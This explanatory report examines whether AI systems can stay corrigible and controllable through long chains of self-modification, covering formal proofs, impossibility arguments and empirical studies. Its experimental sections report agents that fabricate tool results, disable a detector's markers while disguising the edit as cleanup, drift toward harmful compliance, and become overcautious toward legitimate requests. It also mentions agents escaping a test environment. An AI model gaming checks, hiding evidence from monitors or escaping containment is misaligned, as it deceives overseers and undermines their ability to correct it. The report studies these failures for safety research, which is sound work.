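The last flaw was the one Gillen describes, in which overseers run out of visible problems to fix. Harms compares it to an engine that makes a grinding noise. When the noise stops, the mechanic still doesn't know whether the fault is gone. He would normally find out by driving the car, but developers can't safely test an AI system that way when its failure might be irreversible.

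Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values, because a near miss is more likely to be recoverable. There is little evidence either way. In an interview about CAST, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed it, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers.

### Five utilities in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead tries to prove that an agent will be corrigible, starting from a list of requirements in a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under these requirements, the agent should shut down when asked, not prevent people from shutting it down, not try to cause its own shutdown, create only successors that respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

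Nayebi proves these properties in a game between an assistant and a human. The assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can approve the action or switch the assistant off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off
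- keeping the off switch usable
- truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise
- low impact, which penalises actions that change what the assistant or others could achieve later
- success at the task

The weights decrease in that order, with gaps so large that no success at the task can make up for a lie or an action without approval. In a single round, the best policy is therefore to wait, tell the truth and keep the impact low.

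A real assistant would have to learn these utilities from data and would not plan perfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

P(violation) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × learning error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. Larger gaps make C smaller, and the bound falls in proportion to the errors.

The abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history of the game. Ordinary testing estimates only the average, so it can't confirm that this assumption holds.

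An obedient assistant can also carry out harmful instructions. To show that people benefit from the single-round game, Nayebi relies on *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which defines a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and proves that it avoids harm to the user. Shutdown instructability requires a vigilant human, who always switches the assistant off when shutdown has the higher expected value.

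### How the bound grows with the number of steps

For a game of T rounds, the assistant discounts each later round by a further factor of γ, and the bound becomes

P(violation within T rounds) ≤ C′ × ε × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε is the planning error plus 4/(1 − γ) times the learning error, and C′ is a stricter version of C. The sum grows roughly like 1/γᵀ because, as in Tětek and colleagues' result on imperfect agents, the assistant gives very little weight to losses in the distant future.

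The theorem also requires the immediate loss from a violation to exceed anything the assistant could gain from it in later rounds. With γ = 0.99, the later gains could reach 198 times the largest utility of a single round, but the immediate loss can't exceed twice that utility. The theorem therefore does not cover an assistant that plans far ahead.

Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 at best. The actual limit is lower, because the low-impact penalty has to outweigh a future in which all the larger utilities are also at stake. γ has to be below 1/11 to meet every condition. For higher values, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if γ is 1/2 or more, clipping every round to the same range doesn't help, because it reduces the loss from a violation along with the later gains.

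Suppose γ = 0.05, the four safety utilities have weights of about 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the task has a negligible weight. Keeping the chance of a violation below 1% over ten rounds then requires ε to be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each further round makes this limit 20 times stricter. A chain of 500 modifications would need at least 500 rounds, so the bound would be useless for it. Like Tětek and colleagues' bound, this is only an upper limit, and real assistants might do much better.

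Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control, with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no violation occurs, the theorem limits the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ to

e^(−λ²/(2T))

Since λ can't be above 1, this limit is at least about 61%, and for 100 rounds it is at least 99.5%. The proof treats the meter as a supermartingale. If the meter also can't fall below zero, Ville's inequality gives a far better limit, because the chance of the meter ever reaching 1 is then at most its starting level.

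However, each action in the model either raises the meter on average or leaves it unchanged. The meter is a supermartingale only if every approved action leaves control intact, and ruling out lies and unapproved actions doesn't guarantee this. Nothing in the model restores control once some is lost. In the error model's terms, k is 1, so the theorem does not show that Christiano's basin exists.

The guarantee that people benefit is also much weaker over many rounds. It applies only if the lowest expected task utility in any round is at least the highest possible value, and the formula then allows an error of exactly zero.

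### Successors that inherit the values

Creating a successor is one of the actions in the game. Nayebi defines this action so that every successor inherits the same five utilities, which means the requirement for corrigible successors holds by assumption. He suggests that developers could hard-wire the utilities in practice. This leaves out the hardest step in a chain of self-modification, which is showing that a new set of weights or a redesigned training procedure contains the old values.

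In a revised version from 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for any action that changes the assistant's own utilities or their weights, or that gets people to change them. This penalty gives the assistant a reason to protect its values when it modifies itself. But it could also discourage the assistant from helping people correct a mistake in those values, and Christiano's argument depends on that help. Nayebi also states in the revised version that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

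Nayebi considers what happens if someone overwrites the values. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi argues that an efficient randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps. However, "safe" here means that the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, and no number of samples without a violation can establish that.

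## Arguments that permanent control is impossible

Every standard so far leaves some chance of failure, if only because a shared assumption may be false. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that with any such chance, control will eventually fail. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require "a perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter how much the system improves itself or who attacks it. He puts the chance that such a system would wipe out humanity above 99%, a figure based on his belief that control is impossible rather than on data.

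### Yampolskiy's premises

He gives a fuller version of the argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. It has four main premises:

- Control has to last as long as the system exists, while the system keeps learning, modifying itself and dealing with hostile people.
- A loss of control may be final, so there is no second chance.
- No complex software stays free of bugs indefinitely.
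- Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that rewrites its own code.

He concludes that people will sooner or later lose control for good.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the interview into premises and label each by type. The labels do not include "theorem", and none of the four premises is a theorem. The comparison with perpetual motion is a weak analogy. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion in simple and complex machines alike, but Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. So if permanent control is impossible, the reason must be the system's complexity or intelligence.

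The premise about bugs is a well-supported generalisation from experience. But most bugs don't cause a loss of control, and a system can be built to survive many of them. The argument depends on the stronger claim that a fatal bug will eventually appear and that nobody will catch it in time.

Any claim about whether a failure would be final is a forecast. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what present systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

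Yampolskiy supports the premise about verification by pointing out that mathematicians have found errors in proofs that others had trusted for centuries. A program that checks other programs also needs checking, and so does its checker, without end. He adds that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong, even if verification is 99.9% reliable. Such a system would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ per decision. However, this calculation assumes that each decision adds a separate risk. If one proof covers all the decisions, an error in it is a single risk shared by all of them, known as a common-cause failure.

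Yampolskiy's paper quotes an argument labelled a theorem: someone could take an AI program that has been proved safe, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. This shows that proving one program safe doesn't make every other program safe, but it doesn't address whether a developer can control a chain in which every change has to pass a gate.

### Rice's theorem

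Yampolskiy's conclusion sounds much like a theorem in computer science. Henry Gordon Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how the program is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

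No checker can always tell whether a program will ever switch off its monitoring. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program M will finish, by checking a new program that runs M in isolation and switches off the monitoring if and only if M finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. A similar argument applies to every other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, and Nayebi's result that no procedure can decide corrigibility for every agent is of the same kind.

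The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. But this is impractical, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

More importantly, the theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, so it still allows one that does so for many programs and reports that it can't decide the rest.

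### What a cautious gate rejects

A gate can use this freedom by accepting only the changes that it can prove safe. Schmidhuber's and Amin's gates already work this way, and so does part of the Linux operating system. Before Linux runs certain small programs in its core, the eBPF verifier checks them and rejects any that it can't show to be safe, including some that are safe.

Rice's theorem implies that if a gate always reaches a decision and never accepts an unsafe program, it must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only a finite number of safe programs, someone could add them to the gate as a list of exceptions. The gate would then be right about every program, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the rejected safe programs anyone would want.

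Some properties can be enforced with little loss. If a program must never open a network connection, a developer can run it inside a wrapper that blocks such connections, and the gate has to check only the wrapper. A program that would never have opened a connection runs slightly slower but otherwise behaves as before. This works because the wrapper can detect the forbidden action when the program attempts it. No one knows how to build a wrapper that detects an action that will leave people unable to correct the system a year later.

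For properties like that, the gate has to rely on proof, and how much this slows improvement depends on which changes it can prove safe. If only 1% of safe improvements can be proved safe, and these are as useful as the rest, the developer needs 100 safe proposals for each acceptance. That may be practical when proposals are easy to generate. But the most useful changes, such as a new way of reasoning, may be the hardest to prove safe. Suppose 90 of 100 safe changes can be proved safe and improve performance by 0.1% each, while the other ten cannot and improve it by 5% each. The gate would then let the developer improve performance by 9% in total, compared with 78% for a developer who accepted all 100. A developer with less careful competitors would have a strong incentive to weaken the gate.

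Yampolskiy also describes limits on verification that are unrelated to Rice's theorem. Engineers can verify that a small, fixed program matches its design, but they don't know how to prove claims about the physical world or about what people want. A self-modifying system might also store part of its code outside the computer that the verifier examines.

### Effects that no controller can track

Even a correct program may have effects that its designers never considered. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the protest group Stop AI who posts under his first name, bases an impossibility argument on this, developed from the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Remmelt (2024) considers an AI system that can do all the work needed to maintain itself. Its control process has to detect the system's effects on the world, predict where they will lead and correct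 the harmful ones. He argues that some effects will escape this process because the world is more complex than any control process, and that if the system lasts long enough, the uncorrected failures make human extinction more than 99% likely.

He also gives a reason to expect the failures to tend in the same direction. Machines can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and the parts of the system that best maintain and reproduce themselves will become more common. Over time, the system would therefore change its surroundings to suit machines, whatever goals its designers gave it. This report calls such a change drift caused by natural selection.

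The reasoning is not a mathematical proof, and Remmelt said in the LessWrong discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that he never claimed it was. A commenter objected that people and machines in automated chip factories notice and correct errors before failures build up and kill everyone inside. Remmelt replied that such factories depend on a human economy, so if they killed too many workers, nobody would run or supply them. A system that no longer needed people would lose this outside pressure, leaving only its own control process.

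This reply identifies a safeguard that could disappear, but it doesn't show that the control process would then fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every cause of heat loss, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Similarly, a controller could monitor the conditions people need to survive without predicting everything that might change them. It would have to monitor the right conditions and notice a change early enough to reverse it.

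Control is harder the more closely safe and lethal outcomes are mixed. At the time of the discussion, Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to humanity, was working with Landry on a simplified model of this question. The model uses a property called "hashiness", after the hash functions in cryptography, where changing one bit of the input changes about half the output. If the effects of an AI system's actions were like this, a harmless action and a lethal one could look almost the same, and no simple controller could tell them apart. A simple controller with a safety margin could be enough if small differences in action usually led to small differences in outcome. The argument for impossibility assumes that the effects are something close to hash-like, but does not show that they are.

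### Dividing control among several agents

Another commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that an agent always has some chance of going wrong in a given year, and proposed splitting it into several agents whose failures are almost uncorrelated, each with a share of the resources. If one went wrong, the others could stop it.

Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the principle that failures can keep occurring without building up. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail, by running copies in parallel and repeatedly taking a majority vote. The voters can fail too. Suppose each voter gives the wrong output once in a thousand uses, and its three inputs fail independently. The error rate of each copy then settles at about 0.1003%,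 no matter how many stages the computation has. Without the votes, a signal that passed through 5,000 such parts would be about as reliable as a coin toss.

For a chain of self-modification, suppose that several controllers check each change, and that people lose control if most of them fail. If each fails independently with probability p, a majority of three fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

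The first term is the probability that exactly two controllers fail, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability that all three fail. With p = 10⁻³, the total is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With five controllers, the probability that a majority fails is about 10⁻⁸.

Each change could also carry a 10⁻⁴ risk of a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in the training data that makes every controller miss the same problem.

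| Controllers | Risk per change, independent failures only | Risk over 500 changes | Risk per change with common cause | Risk over 500 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 39.4% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 42.3% |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15% | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9% |

Going from three controllers to five makes the risk 300 times smaller if failures are independent, but only about 3% smaller with the common cause. If the common cause were a single flaw that was either present from the start or never present, it would add only 10⁻⁴ to the risk of the whole chain.

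In theory, nine independent controllers would be enough for a billion changes, since the probability that a majority of them fails on any given change is about 10⁻¹³. But the risk that they fail together from a common cause would also have to stay below 10⁻¹¹ per change. At most one in a hundred million of a controller's failures could then be shared with the others, and no practical test could confirm this.

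Remmelt's main objection was that the failures may not stay independent. One part of the machinery might take over another, and it may be hard to say where one agent ends and the next begins. Today's systems make this worry more concrete. In the interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy pointed out that the OpenAI agents that had worked together that summer to escape their test environment were all instances of one model, which would make it easy for them to cooperate. Controllers copied from one model would have the same weakness.

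Redundancy is therefore a good answer to the claim that failures must accumulate. But anyone relying on it must show that the redundant components fail independently, which is very hard.

### Endless control and bounded chains

Remmelt's and Yampolskiy's arguments both rely on unlimited time. If control fails with a constant probability of one in a million per year, the cumulative risk passes 99% only after about 4.6 million years. Over the first century, it is 0.01%. Remmelt says that failures build up "at some unknown rate", and without a rate, a developer can't use the argument to judge whether the next 500 changes are too dangerous.

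Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, for whom one way to prove impossibility would be to show that an AI system can't modify itself with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". Yampolskiy's conclusion is much weaker. He says that AI can become safer, but never 100% safe. A chain with a total risk of 1% is not 100% safe, yet its cumulative failure probability is low and bounded. He answers that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a judgment about how much risk people should accept, and it doesn't imply that a low risk is unattainable.

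It is also unclear whether a chain of major improvements would be endless. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) leaves this question open and gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop improving.

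On Fridman's podcast, he granted that people "can definitely keep up for a while" in defending against more capable systems, but he expects this to end when the gap in intelligence becomes too large. This part of his argument does apply to bounded chains, because a few hundred large improvements could open a wider gap than a billion small ones. He also warns that a sufficiently capable system could escape during the tests meant to decide whether it is safe to release. A developer who limits the number of changes would therefore also need to limit how much capability the system can gain before people check it again.

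## What has been measured in systems that modify themselves

Experiments can partly show how dangerous the next few hundred changes are, and researchers have begun to run them. Most of the systems they study rewrite their own prompts, code or stored notes, while the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed. The failures so far are mostly mild, such as writing broken code or complying with a harmful request. But they are frequent, and the records give some idea of how errors develop from one change to the next.

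### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems uses tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Each iteration then goes through these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
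2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model never changes, and neither do the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing single lines instead of replacing whole files, and making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped when the agents used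 a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two changes that lowered the score. A gate that accepted only improvements, like the ones Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used, would have blocked both. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent without the archive, always building on the latest working version. It made much less progress in this test, which is the closest of their experiments to a simple chain.

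All the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. Zhang and colleagues monitored their performance and code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but in a further experiment one agent raised its score without doing the intended task. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out an invented command and result instead of using a tool. For example, it reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. To measure this, the researchers added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool's output.

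Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment for 150 iterations. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. A comment in the agent's code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so a reader could mistake it for routine cleanup. The selection rule rewards such a change equally whether it is deliberate or accidental. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that such cases were more common when they left it visible.

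### Progress through selection

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of six runs and found little sign that the typical change made the agent better, although a rise from 20% to 50% suggests that it did. In the main SWE-bench run, the average change raised the score by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical change fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

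The changes also showed no sign of fixing the failures that had prompted them. Across 145 changes, the agents went on to solve 12 of the tasks they had failed, while He would have expected about 16 if the choice of task had made no difference. In simulations where the average change had no effect, keeping and building on the lucky ones still produced a best score of about 51%, close to the 50% that Zhang and colleagues observed. Without the archive, the best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%. Selection alone would be enough to produce the gains, though He does not rule out other explanations.

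This matters for control because selection preserves only the behaviour that the score measures. If a typical change alters the results of 13 of 58 tasks, it may also alter behaviour that no task covers, such as how the agent treats permissions, and nothing in the loop would restore it. Some of the 13 altered results are noise, however, because each agent took the tests only once.

He's figures also give a failure rate per change, though only for broken code. In the main run, 51% of attempts produced no working agent. The rate fell from 57% in the first half to 45% in the second. When the original agent wrote every change, the failure rate rose from 58% to 77% as the agents it was editing became less like it. So the failure rate can rise or fall along a chain, depending on which version makes the changes. These failures did no lasting harm, because a program that doesn't run is easy to detect.

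In another experiment, by He, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong. The revisions fixed 28% of its errors but made 31% of its correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on average. Many revisions dropped or reworded a line that controlled the length and format of answers. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, the average loss was at most one percentage point. The two studies differ in other ways, but the result supports freezing the parts of a system that everything else depends on.

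### Safety over successive updates

A benchmark score can rise while safety falls, so some researchers track safety separately. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked the safety of two 7-billion-parameter language models that generated their own coding problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. The researchers tested the models on the same set of harmful requests every ten steps over 200 training steps, and the share of safe responses trended downwards.

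The decline may not be specific to self-modification. Pu and colleagues cite work by Qi and co-authors in which one pass of ordinary training on harmless data made models comply with more harmful requests. An experimenter would have to train a second copy of the model for equally long on coding problems from another source to separate the two effects.

The sharpest fall came without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, summarise useful strategies from its past work over three rounds. Given these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. If the refusal rate fell by the same proportion each round, it fell by about 18% per round.

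They also tested what agents learn from ratings of earlier actions. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds to good ratings offered refunds nobody had asked for. In tests with hand-written records, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings, at the expense of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases. A longer simulation ran for 100 rounds, but each check used only ten test questions, so it could not detect changes smaller than ten percentage points.

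Retained experience can also make a system more cautious. Pu and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and co-authors in which memories of completed tasks made a web-browsing agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusals made unsafe actions less likely, but also led the agent to refuse more legitimate requests.

*SAHOO* reports milder drift over up to 20 cycles. In each cycle, a language model receives feedback on its last answer and tries to improve it, with no change to the model's weights. The paper measures drift with an index that compares the latest answer with the first in meaning, wording, format and statistical pattern. The index averaged 0.335, below the alarm threshold of 0.44, and rose over time on 68 of the 189 tasks. Code and mathematics answers improved without breaking any of the stated rules, but answers to factual questions broke them 170 times, most often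 by including made-up information.

These results are weak evidence about goals. Correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning, so both good and bad corrections can raise the index. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift they prevented. Some of the numbers also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and it attributes 117 drops in quality to a single task that could run for only 20 cycles.

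All these studies measure safety after each update, but a good result may not carry over to the next one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a small language model that researchers trained to be fragile. A single training update on harmless data made its safety scores collapse, and they stayed low after hundreds of further updates. The same happened with harmless data that had not been used to make the model fragile. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. If one arose in a chain, its good test results would not help predict whether the next version is safe.

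### Evaluators that stop measuring

When the evaluator also changes, a rising score may mean only that the test has become easier. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and co-authors (2026) in which an agent's skills and the metrics used to judge them evolved together. Without fixed reference points for the evaluation, one metric for written reports came to pass almost every case, while another score for the agent's skills rose. The metric no longer distinguished good reports from bad ones, so every later change that relied on it was effectively unchecked.

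Pu and colleagues give two related examples. Song and co-authors found that a model's code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. Chen and co-authors found that when one model set problems and another solved them, the two could increasingly agree on wrong answers. A second model is therefore a poor check if it learns from the first.

Even a fixed test can miss many changes in behaviour. Cheng and co-authors, whose work the survey also covers, revised a coding agent in ways that changed its behaviour. The project's own tests rejected 25.3% of these revisions. A test suite designed for the purpose rejected 59.9%, which would still let about 40% through.

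Robots are harder to check, because nobody can simply rerun the task in software. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) write that an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object can miss what its sensors don't detect. Training may then reinforce the error, and restoring an earlier version of the software won't repair a damaged object. Luo and colleagues found no study of physical systems that isolated the gains from improving the improvement process itself.

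### What successors inherit from training data

A system can pass on a fault even when the data it produces looks clean. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model still picked up the trait. Misalignment transferred in the same way, but transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models.

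Gong and colleagues treat this result as one way unsafe tendencies can reach later versions. The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but this offers little protection because a system that retrains itself usually builds on its own base. A gate that inspects only the content of the training data would therefore miss the problem. But the experiment covers one transfer from teacher to student, so it does not show whether a trait would grow, fade or stay the same over 50 transfers.

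Training a system on its own output can also make it less capable. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows two small language models through five generations and compares each with a copy that kept training on real text. The gap widened over the generations. By the fifth, one model's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times its copy's, and the other's was 1.46 times its copy's. Pu and colleagues report that a study by Wyllie and co-authors found that gaps in accuracy between demographic groups grew over ten generations.

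These models got steadily worse instead of failing suddenly. But Gong and colleagues caution in their survey that a model that produces worse text hasn't necessarily become less safe. They also note that well-known demonstrations of misaligned behaviour after a single round of training do not by themselves establish drift over many rounds.

### Independent, correlated or growing errors

The clearest evidence on how errors are related comes from models that keep updating their weights while they read and write. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) compares two identical copies of a model given the same passage. One copy keeps the resulting updates and the other discards them. The paper measures how much worse the first copy then is at predicting real text.

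| | First passages | Last passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| Median loss | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Losses above 0.5 | 0 of 72 | 12 of 72 |

A loss of 0.5 means that perplexity is about 65% higher. The average loss grew seventeenfold while the median fell, so the typical update became less harmful and a few became very harmful. Someone who watched only the median would have concluded that the system was getting safer. All 12 large losses came from four of the 24 text sequences, whereas 12 losses spread at random among the 72 comparisons would have involved about ten sequences. Once a loss had passed 0.5, it stayed above that level in the later passages sampled. The errors were therefore correlated, persistent and, on average, growing.

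Other systems stay stable for much longer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports on chains of 10,000 edits to a language model's weights, each meant to change one stored fact. Editing methods that ignored the earlier edits made the weights grow without limit and badly damaged the model's general understanding of language within a few hundred edits. A method designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once kept that understanding intact through all 10,000. In the simple error model used for Christiano's argument, the first kind of method lets existing errors grow, while the second keeps them in check. Whether errors build up can therefore depend on how a system makes its changes as well as how many it makes. However, people chose the edits in these experiments, so no process was selecting for harmful changes.

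### Inferences from short chains

Most real chains are far too short to test the standards theorists have proposed. Pu and colleagues list 15 self-edits for the coding agent SICA, two training cycles for the system MASS, and 100 search iterations for Hyperagents. They warn that these units are not comparable, since one training cycle can change far more than one edit. The last column below shows what one could have concluded from each chain if every step had been clean and independent.

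| Source | What changed | Steps | Upper limit on the failure rate per step (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Stored strategies | 3 | 63% |
| *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* | Weights | 5 | 45% |
| *SAHOO* | Answers | 20 | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent code | 80 | 3.7% |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights | 200 | 1.5% |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | Stored facts | 10,000 | 0.03% |

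If the total risk is to stay within 1%, even the limit in the last row is 15 times too high for a chain of 500 changes and 30 million times too high for a chain of a billion.

Running many short chains can tighten the limit for early cycles, but not for later ones. The 189 tasks in *SAHOO* allowed up to 3,780 cycles in total. If all of these had been clean, the limit would be 0.08% per cycle, but it would apply only to the first 20 cycles of a chain. It would not cover the 500th, when the system may be more capable or its evaluator may have decayed.

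The failures that researchers observed are also not losses of control, so their rates can't simply be substituted for p in the earlier formulas. Estimating p from them would require knowing how many mild failures occur for each severe one, which nobody has measured. Suppose 51% of attempts fail, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, and one in every 25,000 failures is a loss of control. The risk per change would then be about 1 in 50,000, the limit for 500 changes. For a billion changes, even one loss of control per billion failures would be about 50 times the limit.

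Detecting a rise in the failure rate would take even longer. Suppose the rate doubles from 1% in the first half of a chain to 2% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard test at the 5% level, an experimenter would need about 2,300 changes in each half, and more if the failures are correlated. No chain in which a system chose its own changes comes close to that length. If the rate doubled from 10⁻¹¹, each half would need more than two trillion changes.

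## Human oversight and the standards AI developers apply now

People at AI companies already use each model to help build the next one, and outsiders see little of this work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. The companies also write the rules on when this automation calls for stronger safeguards, and they largely judge their own compliance.

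### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

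By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the evaluator may share that tendency, and sampling more tasks would not correct the error. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to judge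 AI work and the lack of a standard method.

The jump from 1% to 26% also doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all tasks into level 4.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

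Tests with automatic scores show the fastest progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* describes one such test, in which a model must speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley replied that models will take over junior research work before they take over choosing which problems to study. If he is right, people will keep control of the direction of research for some time after they stop doing most of it.

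### METR's estimate of the acceleration

In November 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main results. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. On an index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

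METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the real gain may be smaller.

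Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This may well be true, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

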